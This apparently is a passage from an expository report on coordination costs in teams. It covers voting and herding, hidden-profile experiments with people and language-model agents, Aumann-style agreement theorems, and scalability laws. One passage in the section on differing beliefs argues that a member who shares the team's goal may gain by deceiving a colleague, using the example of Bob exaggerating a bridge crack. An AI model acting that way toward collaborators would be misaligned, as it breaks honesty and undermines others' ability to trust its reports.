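The court can vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, or vote directly on the conclusion. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose there are 101 judges, each right 60% of the time on each premise, and all their judgements are independent. If the defendant is in fact liable, the court will reach that verdict about 96% of the time by voting on the premises. But each judge has only a 36% chance of accepting both premises, so the court will find the defendant liable less than 1% of the time by voting on the conclusion.

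Voting on the conclusion does slightly better when the defendant is not liable, since it almost always gives that answer. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time on each premise, the two procedures are about equally accurate if each premise is true half the time. A team therefore needs some idea of how reliable its members are on each question to choose a procedure, and jury theorems about a single question don't settle the choice.

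### Herding

Members who act one after another can see what others chose before them. Economists call it a herd when everyone from some point on makes the same choice. In a cascade, the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence a member could have, so later choices add no new information.

Suppose 1,000 members choose in turn between two suppliers, one reliable and one not. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If the first two choose supplier A, the third can infer that both had evidence for A. Even if the third member's own evidence favours B, A is still more likely to be the reliable supplier. The third therefore chooses A either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth and everyone after are in the same position as the third, and also choose A.

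If members follow their own evidence whenever the other evidence is balanced, a herd starts after an average of 3.4 choices. The herd settles on the wrong supplier 15.5% of the time, regardless of how many members choose later. A simultaneous vote by 101 members would almost never pick the wrong supplier.

Here the members lose because each considers only their own choice. A team could tell its first 21 members to follow their own evidence and everyone else to follow the majority of those 21. Some early members would have to choose the supplier that looks worse to them given the choices before theirs, but the later members would be right 97% of the time. The expected number of good choices would rise from about 844 to 968. Stopping this first phase early when the evidence was one-sided would do better still.

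In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) worked out the best rules for such a team. In their introductory example, a professor and then a student each choose between a highbrow and a lowbrow topic. Each has private evidence, which can at most double the odds that the highbrow topic is right. If the initial probability that it is right is below 1/3, the odds are below 1 to 2, and even doubling them leaves the highbrow topic less likely to be right. A professor who cares only about their own paper will then choose the lowbrow topic whatever their evidence, so the student learns nothing from that choice.

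A professor who cares only about the student's success ignores private evidence only when the highbrow topic's initial probability is below 1/5. At 1/5, the odds are 1 to 4, so even the strongest possible evidence from both the professor and the student would only make the odds even. Above 1/5, the professor sometimes chooses the highbrow topic despite still thinking it is less likely, to show the student that the professor has strong evidence for it.

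Smith and colleagues extend this to an endless line of members who share an objective that gives later results less weight than earlier ones. When the strength of private evidence is limited, the range of beliefs that produces a cascade shrinks as the team gives the future more weight, but it never disappears. A herd still starts eventually, because at some point the benefit to later members is too small to justify another choice that looks wrong. The herd can be wrong, and the probability of this approaches zero only as the team comes to value future results almost as much as present ones.

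Smith and colleagues also find that, under a condition that many common distributions of evidence meet, members should lean against the popular choice, and more strongly as it becomes more popular. Later members then learn more from an unpopular choice, because a member needs strong evidence to make one. They cite an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer (2020) that found some behaviour of this kind among altruistic participants.

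These results depend on members seeing only one another's choices. If the members in the supplier example could also share their evidence, the third member's evidence for B would reach the fourth, and the group would keep learning. Sharing probabilities would convey more than sharing choices alone, though it has its own difficulties.

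## Discussion that leaves out what only one member knows

Discussing a question before a vote lets members share facts as well as opinions. But people tend to spend the time on facts everyone already knows, and a fact that would change the decision may never come up. This can happen even when everybody wants the right answer and talking takes no time or effort.

### A hidden profile

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, but the group can identify the right one if members pool the facts that only one of them knows. Suppose four people must choose either Ann or Ben to run a laboratory, and every point in the table counts equally.

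| Who knows it | Points in Ann's favour | Points in Ben's favour |
|---|---|---|
| All four members | Good references | Good references, long experience, clear speaker |
| Member 1 only | Won a large grant | None |
| Member 2 only | Cut equipment costs | None |
| Member 3 only | Kept staff from leaving | None |
| Member 4 only | Excellent safety record | None |

Each of the four members knows two points in favour of Ann and three in favour of Ben, so without discussion they would all choose Ben. Between them, they know five points for Ann and the same three for Ben.

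Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. There were 16 items of information about each candidate. Candidate A had eight positive and four negative items, while B and C each had four of each kind. The rest were neutral.

In some groups, every member read all the items. In others, each member read ten items about each candidate, including only two of A's positive items but all four of A's negative ones. In some of these groups, all the members read descriptions that favoured B. In the rest, Stasser and Titus gave two members descriptions that favoured B and the other two descriptions that favoured C, because they expected disagreement to produce a more thorough discussion. Between them, the members of every group had read enough to rebuild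 the full descriptions.

| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial descriptions favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial descriptions split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

The students knew that other members might have information they lacked, but discussion still moved them slightly further from the best candidate. Disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help. Seven groups with partial descriptions chose A, and each had at least two members who preferred A from the start. In 52 of the experiment's 56 groups, the winning candidate had started with the most support or tied for the most.

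### Why common facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus explained the result partly by sampling. Members mention only some of what they know, so a fact that more people hold has more chances to come up. If each holder mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, a fact with *k* holders comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If each member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four members of a group know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. In a group of ten, the first figure rises to 97%, but the second stays at 30%.

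In the choice between Ann and Ben, members would mention an average of 2.3 points in Ben's favor and 2.0 in Ann's. If they also remember everything they read and weigh it correctly, a member needs to hear at least two of the other members' unique facts to prefer Ann. All four members end up preferring her in only 8% of discussions, and nobody does in 65%. If *p* were 0.9, all four would prefer her 95% of the time.

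A group can fail to discuss what only one member knows even when its members have no conflict of interest. Members cannot tell which of their facts are unique, and a group that knows a great deal doesn't have time to discuss all of it.

### Early preferences and confirmed facts

Members who already prefer an option are more likely to remember and mention facts that support it. In a hidden profile, nearly everyone starts out preferring a wrong option, so the facts that support the right one are less likely to come up.

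Early preferences can harm a decision even when all the facts are shared. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010), Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues gave participants information about three candidates for a professorship, either in one complete list or in three partial lists that together contained everything.

| How participants received the facts | Correct choices |
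|---|---|
| Alone, in one complete list | 87% |
| Alone, in three partial lists at once | 78% |
| Alone, in one partial list, then the other two after a preliminary choice | 25% |
| In groups of three, with one partial list each | 7% |

People who made a preliminary choice eventually saw every fact, but most kept their original candidate, probably because people examine evidence against their view more closely and so find more faults in it. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that groups of three such people would be right only 16% of the time if they decided by majority, and 58% of the time if one member who had found the right answer could always persuade the others. Each row covers only 15 to 18 people or groups, so the gap between 25% and 7% could be due to chance.

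People also tend to trust a fact more when others confirm that they have it too, and no one else can do this for a fact that only one member knows. Faulmüller and colleagues tested whether people needed this confirmation to stay attached to a first choice. Participants read a written discussion in which two colleagues confirmed facts that mostly favoured candidate B. Of those who had initially preferred C, 58% stayed with C, 19% switched to B, and 23% chose A, the best candidate. Early preferences could therefore mislead people without any confirmation from others.

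### What helps human groups

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups mentioned far more common facts than unique ones, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned a larger share of their unique facts made better decisions.

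Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar pattern in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups mostly discussed facts that all three members knew, but only the amount of unique information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

But getting people to say more is not always enough. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a procedure in which members argue for the options before settling on one. Groups that used it discussed more information of both kinds, but according to Faulmüller and colleagues, they did not make better decisions. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) conclude that groups need to both discuss and process information more intensively and with less bias.

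A devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option, may help with both. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups using this technique made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more emotional conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the common facts are more misleading. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* recommends asking members to recall relevant facts before they meet, which makes them more likely to mention what only they know. Faulmüller and colleagues' results suggest that members should also avoid choosing an option until they have seen everyone's facts.

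### Whether the participants shared a goal

Stasser and Titus's students took part to meet a course requirement, and the choice of candidate made no difference to them. They had no reason to hide information, but they may have wanted to finish early, avoid an argument or defend an opinion they had already given. Under the replacement test, any losses these motives caused count as incentive conflict.

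Later studies paid people for being right. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) recruited 24 groups of four people. Each person earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group answered correctly, so nobody could gain by withholding a fact. Members with partial information were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

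Faulmüller and colleagues offered vouchers for correct answers, and participants who worked alone had nobody to impress or contradict. Most of those who made a preliminary choice still got the answer wrong. Social motives probably add to the problem in real meetings, but much of it would remain even if everyone cared only about the right answer.

### Groups of language models

Li and colleagues also built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language model agents. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate a village. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out West City, but together they do. Of the other two agents, one knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the other knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck.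 Together, these two facts rule out East Town. The agents should therefore choose North Hill.

Three of the tasks were new, five came from studies of people, and GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if agents usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed it when given only some, before any discussion. They did not select tasks by how well discussion worked, so the selection does not explain why discussion worked badly.

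Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 39.4%. Discussion did not change GPT-5 Nano's accuracy. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than with all the facts. These models date from 2025.

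The agents could use the facts once they had them. Li and colleagues tried several ways of running the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what others have said | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

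In the exchange procedure, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and votes. The procedure works even when agents are not told that their information differs.

Telling agents to share everything was less effective. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 23% of the time in ordinary discussion and 47% of the time with that instruction. The standard instructions may have made sharing harder than necessary, because they asked for replies of one or two sentences and did not mention that other agents had different facts. A team's designer could easily change both.

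Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. The evidence on group size is limited, since Li and colleagues used only five to seven tasks for every group size except four agents, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

### Whether better models avoid the failure

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test on its own models. Groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. A group succeeded if most of its members chose the better option. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time.

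Most of the models did worse in groups than a coin toss would have. The results for Mythos 5 show that language models don't have to fail this way, though groups of Mythos 5 agents still got about one episode in seven wrong on problems that a single agent could solve.

Anthropic says that more intelligent models perform better on these tasks. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicted how well groups would do. These findings are compatible because Anthropic compared models from one company, while Li and colleagues compared four families. Within the Gemini 2.5 family, the more capable models also performed better in groups, but the GPT-5 models did not clearly outperform GPT-4.1 Mini.

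Other results also show that a stronger model can make a worse group. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 95% of the time when given all the facts, but its groups were right only 43% of the time after agents took turns speaking. Mistral-24B was right less often with all the facts (91%), but its groups were right slightly more often (47%).

This may be partly because pooling facts depends on habits that reasoning tests don't measure. Li and colleagues noticed that the better models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for missing information, while weaker ones agreed on an option before members had shared the facts that only they knew. Future models may acquire these habits, but higher scores on individual reasoning don't guarantee it.

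Training agents to give more weight to information from a single member could also make them easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this risk separately by giving an agent four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Newer models were better at working out which source to distrust. But a group has to guard against false information while still using what only one member knows, and it may be hard to tell whether a member who disagrees with the rest has a crucial fact or is wrong.

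### Steering the discussion

Babu and colleagues' method, Consilience, tries to draw out unique facts by deciding what kind of contribution a group needs next. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The system then calculates six measures:

- uncertainty in the group's average probabilities;
- disagreement between the agents;
- how much the last message repeated earlier ones;
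- how much new, relevant evidence it added;
- the length of the discussion;
- premature consensus, when the group becomes more than 70% confident early on without much new evidence.

A weighted sum of these measures gives a score for the state of the discussion. New evidence improves the score, and the other five make it worse.

A controller then proposes one of four actions: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, seek a new fact, or ask an agent that has said little to contribute evidence. The controller can be a set of fixed rules, a small neural network or a language model, and some versions can also end the discussion. For a challenge or clarification, the system calls on the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average. For the other two actions, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, since that agent may have facts it hasn't shared.

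Before adding a message to the discussion, the system tries out every available action and sees how each would change the score. The regret of the proposed action is the difference between its result and the best one. If the regret exceeds a threshold, the system takes the best action instead. To set the threshold for a given round, Babu and colleagues collect the regrets from *n* earlier discussions that reached that round and take the *k*th smallest, where

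*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 earlier discussions and α set to 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest regret. If the new discussion resembles the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's proposal will stay within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This guarantee covers only one round and the system's own score, not whether the group reaches the right answer.

When the discussion ends, the agents vote, and the answer with the most votes wins. If the vote is tied, the system adds up the confidence of each answer's supporters.

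On HiddenBench, the version with fixed rules averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns and 70% for single agents with all the facts. Babu and colleagues took the figures for turn-taking and full information from baseline results, so differences in set-up could account for part of the gap. Without the regret check, the same rules averaged 82%, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing which agent to ask and what to ask it for. Removing the action that brings in quiet agents lowered accuracy more than removing any other action.

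The gain was smaller on travel-planning tasks that Babu and colleagues generated. The best version was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for turn-taking. Agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them were right only 37% of the time, so collecting the evidence was not the only difficulty.

Consilience also uses much more computation than ordinary discussion. With four agents and four actions to try, the system generates four possible messages and 16 new sets of probabilities each round, then keeps one message and four sets. When the facts fit into a short list, it is simpler for every agent to disclose everything at the start, which nearly eliminated the failure in Li and colleagues' tests. Steering could be more useful when agents hold more information than their colleagues can read, but neither set of tasks tests that.

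## Same goals, different beliefs

Even after a group has shared every fact, its members may disagree about what the facts imply. Suppose Alice and Bob have to get medicine to a village. The quickest route crosses a damaged bridge, and the trip is worth 100 if the bridge holds and nothing if it collapses. A longer, safe road is worth 60. Alice thinks the bridge has a 90% chance of holding, so she expects that route to be worth 90, which is 30 more than the road. Bob thinks the chance is 10%, so he expects it to be worth 10, which is 50 less than the road. Both care only about the village, but each thinks the other's plan would help it less.

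People who share goals can even have a reason to deceive each other if their beliefs differ enough. Suppose Alice will choose the route, and Bob finds a crack that should divide the odds of the bridge holding by three. If he reports it accurately, Alice's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and she still takes the bridge. If he exaggerates and she divides her odds by nine, her estimate drops to 50% and she takes the road. Bob now gives the bridge less than a 4% chance of holding, so by his estimate the lie raises the trip's expected value from under 4 to 60.

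Any loss is a residual coordination cost, because replacing Alice and Bob with people who were more devoted to the village but had the same beliefs wouldn't change it. But Alice and Bob couldn't agree beforehand on the size of the loss, because they would use different probabilities to calculate it.

### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that some disagreements of this kind are impossible between ideal reasoners. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers two people who assign probabilities to the same event, and assumes that:

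- they have a common prior, meaning the same starting probabilities before either receives private evidence;
- each updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence;
- the resulting probabilities, called posteriors, are common knowledge between them.

Their posteriors must then be equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence.

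The proof starts by sorting the possible states of the world into groups whose members Alice can't tell apart, and doing the same for Bob. If the posteriors are common knowledge, so is some set of states *P* within which Alice's posterior is always *q* and Bob's is also constant. *P* consists of whole groups from Alice's sorting. The event has probability *q* in each of them, so it has probability *q* in *P* as a whole. *P* also consists of whole groups from Bob's sorting, so by the same reasoning his posterior is the event's probability in *P*, which is *q*.

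Alice and Bob can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob can tell only whether it is 4. The event is {1, 4}, and the true state is 1. Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob thinks the state could be 3, in which case Alice wouldn't know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

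If Bob now says "1/3", he tells Alice nothing new about his posterior, but he publicly rules out state 4. Alice would then say "0" in state 3, so when she says "1/2", she rules out state 3 too. Bob is left with states 1 and 2, and changes his posterior to 1/2.

### Talking until the estimates match

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) analyzes conversations in which two people take turns announcing their posteriors and revise them after each announcement. It shows that these conversations always end in agreement if the two people have a common prior and each can distinguish only finitely many situations.

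Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and the event is {3, 4}. Alice can tell which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Bob can tell which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1.

| Speaker | Announcement | States it rules out | States publicly possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
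| Bob | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

Alice's second announcement repeats her first, but it lets Bob rule out state 4. In that state, she would have been certain of the event after hearing him announce 1/2.

The conversation can take much longer. For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which both people repeat their conflicting numbers for *n* − 1 steps and agree only at step *n*. An observer might think they were being stubborn. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later argue in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context.

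Exchanging estimates can also be inefficient. In an example from *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), two agents each observe a number from 1 to *k*, and their first exchange reveals only whether either number is at an end of the range. The process takes as many steps as the smallest distance from either number to its nearest end of the range, counting the end itself as one. If *k* is 1,000 and the numbers are 400 and 500, the process takes 400 steps, but an agent could send its number directly in ten bits.

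### Agreement without the answer

People can agree immediately and still miss what they could have learned from each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin toss and are asked how likely it is that the results differ. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to match it or not, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Their posteriors are now common knowledge, and announcing them again will never change them. But if either told the other "heads" or "tails", the listener would know the answer. A team that scored 1 for correctly saying whether the results differ would average 0.5 by exchanging estimates and 1 by sending a single bit of evidence.

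Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases don't arise for almost all priors, and a single round of exact announcements leads to the same posterior as pooling all the evidence. If Bob's coin landed heads 50.01% of the time, for example, Alice would say 49.99% after seeing heads and 50.01% after seeing tails, so Bob could infer her result. But if she rounded her estimate to the nearest whole percent, she would say 50% either way, and Bob couldn't infer it.

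Even an unrounded estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Aumann considers two people who toss the same coin and initially think every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone who has seen one tail gives the next toss a 1/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen one head and three tails. Suppose Alice has seen three heads and one tail, and Bob announces 1/3. If he has seen one toss, their combined evidence gives a 4/7 chance of heads, and if he has seen four, it gives 1/2. They could keep exchanging estimates until they agreed, but it would be quicker for Bob to tell Alice how many heads and tails he saw.

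### Whether rational people should start alike

Aumann traces the common prior to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

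In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists allow people to have different preferences but not different starting probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person. The question also applies to teams, whose members share preferences by definition but may start with different probabilities.

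In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) gives arguments on both sides. He first considers two people, Alice and Bob, whose priors differ because they had different teachers. Before they met those teachers, they may have had the same prior, in which case the teaching was just different evidence. One can repeat this argument for every earlier influence, perhaps as far back as their genes. Even then, Alice might wonder why she should trust the prior her genes happened to give her more than Bob's.

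Aaronson nevertheless concludes that the common prior is a poor idealization for explaining where disagreement comes from. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly create five-year-olds' priors over religions, so the children are not updating a shared prior. He also doubts that anything could determine the one correct prior. For example, a rule that favours simple explanations depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

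A team can often decide without settling this dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob have different priors about the bridge but agree that a sound bridge is nine times as likely as a weak one to pass a load test. Each pass multiplies both Alice's and Bob's odds that the bridge is sound by nine.

| Tests passed | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate | Bob's preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | Road |
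| 1 | 98.8% | 50% | Road |
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% | Bridge |

After two passes, they choose the same route, although Alice's odds are still 81 times Bob's. If each test lowers the payoff by 5, Alice should prefer losing 10 on tests to losing 30 by taking the road. But if they disagreed about what the test showed, testing might not lead them to agree. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* makes the more general point that there are still limits on what can happen without a common prior.

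When no test is available, the team can agree in advance on a rule, such as letting one member decide or averaging everyone's estimates. Averaging gives the bridge a 50% chance, so Alice and Bob would take the road. Alice would still think this was a mistake, but she might accept the rule if she expected it to work well over many decisions.

### How much talk agreement takes

Aaronson expected to find that honest people disagree because reaching agreement takes too much communication. He found instead that two people with a common prior can agree approximately after a number of messages that doesn't depend on how much they know. If they take turns to announce their estimates, then after at most

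1/(δε²)

messages, their estimates will differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 0.1 with probability 90%, they need at most 1,000 messages. To agree within 0.01 with probability 99%, they may need a million.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates over all states the prior allows. As long as Alice and Bob differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². Every estimate lies between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and the disagreement must end within the bound. In some cases, announcing estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages even though a better method needs only two.

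The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the probability of agreement comes from the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong, Alice and Bob may take much longer to agree, or they may quickly agree on an estimate that is far from the truth.

Aaronson also contrasts this process with an ordinary argument. If Alice tells Bob that her estimate is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to average 90%, whatever he thought before. If she expects him to move only from 10% to 15%, she doesn't believe they meet the theorem's conditions.

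For *N* people connected by a network, agreement between every pair takes on the order of *Nd*²/(δε²) messages, where *d* is the largest number of links a message has to cross between any two people. If everyone communicates through one coordinator, *d* is 2 and the bound grows linearly with *N*. Making it likely that everyone agrees at the same time requires dividing δ by *N*², so the bound then grows as *N*³.

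The calculations are a more serious obstacle. Aaronson assumes that the two people can evaluate the quantity for any state and can sample states that fit what either of them might know. Under these assumptions, they can imitate ideal Bayesians so well that their messages can be distinguished from those of ideal Bayesians with only negligible probability. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), so halving ε multiplies the exponent by 64. Aaronson called the procedure impractical but expected others to improve it.

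Reasoners with limited computing power can also disagree for reasons other than private evidence. Aaronson cites economist Robin Hanson's result that, under certain assumptions, if such reasoners agree to disagree, they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as the answer to a calculation.

### Many agents and many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends Aaronson's approach to *N* agents (people or AI systems) that must agree about *M* objectives. For each objective, a function scores every possible state between 0 and 1, and the agents must approximately agree on its expected value. They may have different priors. Nayebi otherwise assumes favourable conditions: there are finitely many states, everyone knows what each agent can distinguish, and the agents send honest messages. In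 the main results, the agents are also perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Nayebi proves that, in the worst cases, any method of reaching agreement needs on the order of

*MN*² log(1/ε)

bits, and concludes that agents should try to agree on a short list of objectives. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the proof uses agents that do share a prior and counts the bits pair by pair. The factor *N*² need not apply to every large team. If 1,000 agents each hold one number and want to know the average, they can send their numbers to a coordinator and receive the answer in 1,998 messages, although there are 499,500 pairs.

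Nayebi also gives an upper limit on the number of messages needed, which is on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²),

where *D* is the largest number of states for any objective. The first term is the cost of finding a common prior, and the second is the cost of agreeing once the agents have one. A task with 20 independent yes-or-no features has about a million states. For two agents with one objective, the first term is then about four million, and with 40 features it is over four trillion. The second term is pessimistic, since Aaronson's theorem gives *N*⁵ for the same arrangement of agents in a ring.

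The first term may not cover every difference in priors. The proof assumes that as long as the agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message and learn from it. But if Alice and Bob have no private evidence about the bridge and already know each other's estimates, repeating "90%" and "10%" will surprise neither of them. They could still decide to adopt a common prior, but exchanging estimates would not make them do so.

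When computing power is limited, Nayebi's procedure can take time exponential in *D*. A common prior removes that part, but the rest can still be enormous. For two agents that share a prior and only need to agree to within 0.5 half the time, Nayebi calculates a bound of about 10 to the power of 10¹³ operations if they must also pass for ideal Bayesians. This is an upper bound for one general procedure, so two agents may need far less work.

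Nayebi's lower bound for rare events implies that agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples to find a small difference ν between their priors. Two agents could therefore agree on thousands of ordinary cases and still disagree about a one-in-a-million accident.

Other methods may avoid some of these costs. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) prove bounds for agreement on several quantities at once, and these bounds don't depend on how complex the problem is. Nayebi's comparison of the research lists their approach as suitable for agents with limited computing power and no common prior.

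### How copies come to disagree

Copies of one AI model come closer to a common prior than people do. Given the same text, they assign almost exactly the same probabilities to what comes next. Aaronson's search for the first influence also ends at a clear point for copies, because they were the same model until they received different inputs or further training. But a common prior also requires rational updating. A copy's estimate may depend on the order in which it reads two reports or on how a question is phrased, neither of which should matter to an ideal Bayesian.

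Training can settle many questions before the copies start work. In a discussion of Nayebi's results under *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, one participant argues that this doesn't avoid the lower bound, because someone has to supply the necessary bits at some point. Another accepts this but replies that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to supply than others. The developer pays for training once and can then reuse the weights for every copy.

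When copies disagree because they have seen different things since training, they can resolve the disagreement by sharing the relevant evidence. However, if one copy sends a 2,000-token report to 999 others, they have to read almost two million tokens in total. Sending only an estimate takes a few tokens, but the recipient may count the same evidence twice. Suppose two copies start with even odds that a bridge will hold, and an inspection report should divide the odds by nine. The first copy reads the report and announces 10%, and the second adopts that estimate. If the second copy later reads the report without realizing that the estimate was based on it, it divides the odds by nine again and ends up at about 1%. Naming the source of each estimate would prevent this while adding few tokens.

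Over a long task, copies may also shorten their notes to save space. A copy that keeps the conclusion "the bridge is unsafe" but deletes the report it came from can no longer show others why it believes this, so its disagreement with them may look like a difference in priors. The team can avoid this by storing the report and rereading it when copies disagree.

Copies with the same evidence can still reach different beliefs because their reasoning is limited. One might make an arithmetic error or stop before noticing an important consequence. If it shows its working, another copy can check it, which may be much quicker than repeating the task. Repeating the task may not settle judgements that are hard to check, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

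Differences in belief that come from later training are harder to resolve by talking. If a developer trains one copy further on bridge failures and another on successful repairs, their weights will differ, and neither may be able to list the examples that changed its estimates. If the developer kept those examples, each copy could read a selection of the other's or train on them. Otherwise, the copies can run new tests, as Alice and Bob did, or the developer can return both to their original weights, but then both lose what they learned from the extra training.

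## How output grows as more workers are added

Reading reports, finding the right expert and agreeing on a shared record all take time that a group could spend on the work. Two formulas that engineers devised for computer processors estimate how these delays limit output as a group grows. Processors have no interests of their own, so the losses the formulas describe are all coordination costs that remain even when goals are shared.

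### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours. Five of those hours go on steps that only one person can do at a time, such as choosing the design and assembling the finished parts. The other 95 hours can be split evenly among any number of people. With *N* workers, the job takes 5 + 95/*N* hours. Ten workers need 14.5 hours, which makes them 6.9 times as fast as one. A thousand workers need 5.1 hours and are 19.6 times as fast. No group can finish in less than five hours, so none can be more than 20 times as fast.

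In general, if a share *a* of the work is serial, *N* workers need *a* + (1 − *a*)/*N* of the time that one worker needs. Their speedup is therefore

*S*(*N*) = *N*/(1 + *a*(*N* − 1)),

which approaches 1/*a* as the group grows. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), his 1967 paper described the limit but gave no equation.

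Amdahl's law describes the best case, in which workers share the divisible work evenly without interfering with each other. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared this limit with the speedup of language model teams whose tasks were assigned in advance. Even on highly parallel work, the typical speedup was 2.19, significantly below the limit. The share of work that must be done in sequence may also grow with the group, as in Radner's model, where more managers need more rounds to combine their subtotals.

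### The universal scalability law

In Amdahl's law, workers may have to wait for a serial step, but they never have to keep up with one another's changes. In 1993, Neil Gunther extended the law to include this cost. Suppose that in the 100-hour job, each worker also spends 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, keeping up with each colleague. The job then takes

5 + 95/*N* + 0.01(*N* − 1) hours.

With 1,000 workers, each spends ten hours keeping up with the others, and the job takes 15.1 hours instead of 5.1. Dividing the 100 hours that one worker needs by the group's time gives Gunther's universal scalability law:

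*C*(*N*) = *N*/(1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1)).

Here *C*(*N*) is the group's output per hour divided by one worker's. The number *a* measures contention, the delay caused by workers waiting for the same resource or the same serial step. The number *b* measures coherency cost, the effort of keeping everyone's copy of shared information consistent. This effort grows with the number of pairs of workers. In the example, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.0001.

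| Workers | Output with contention only | Output with contention and coherency cost |
|---|---|---|
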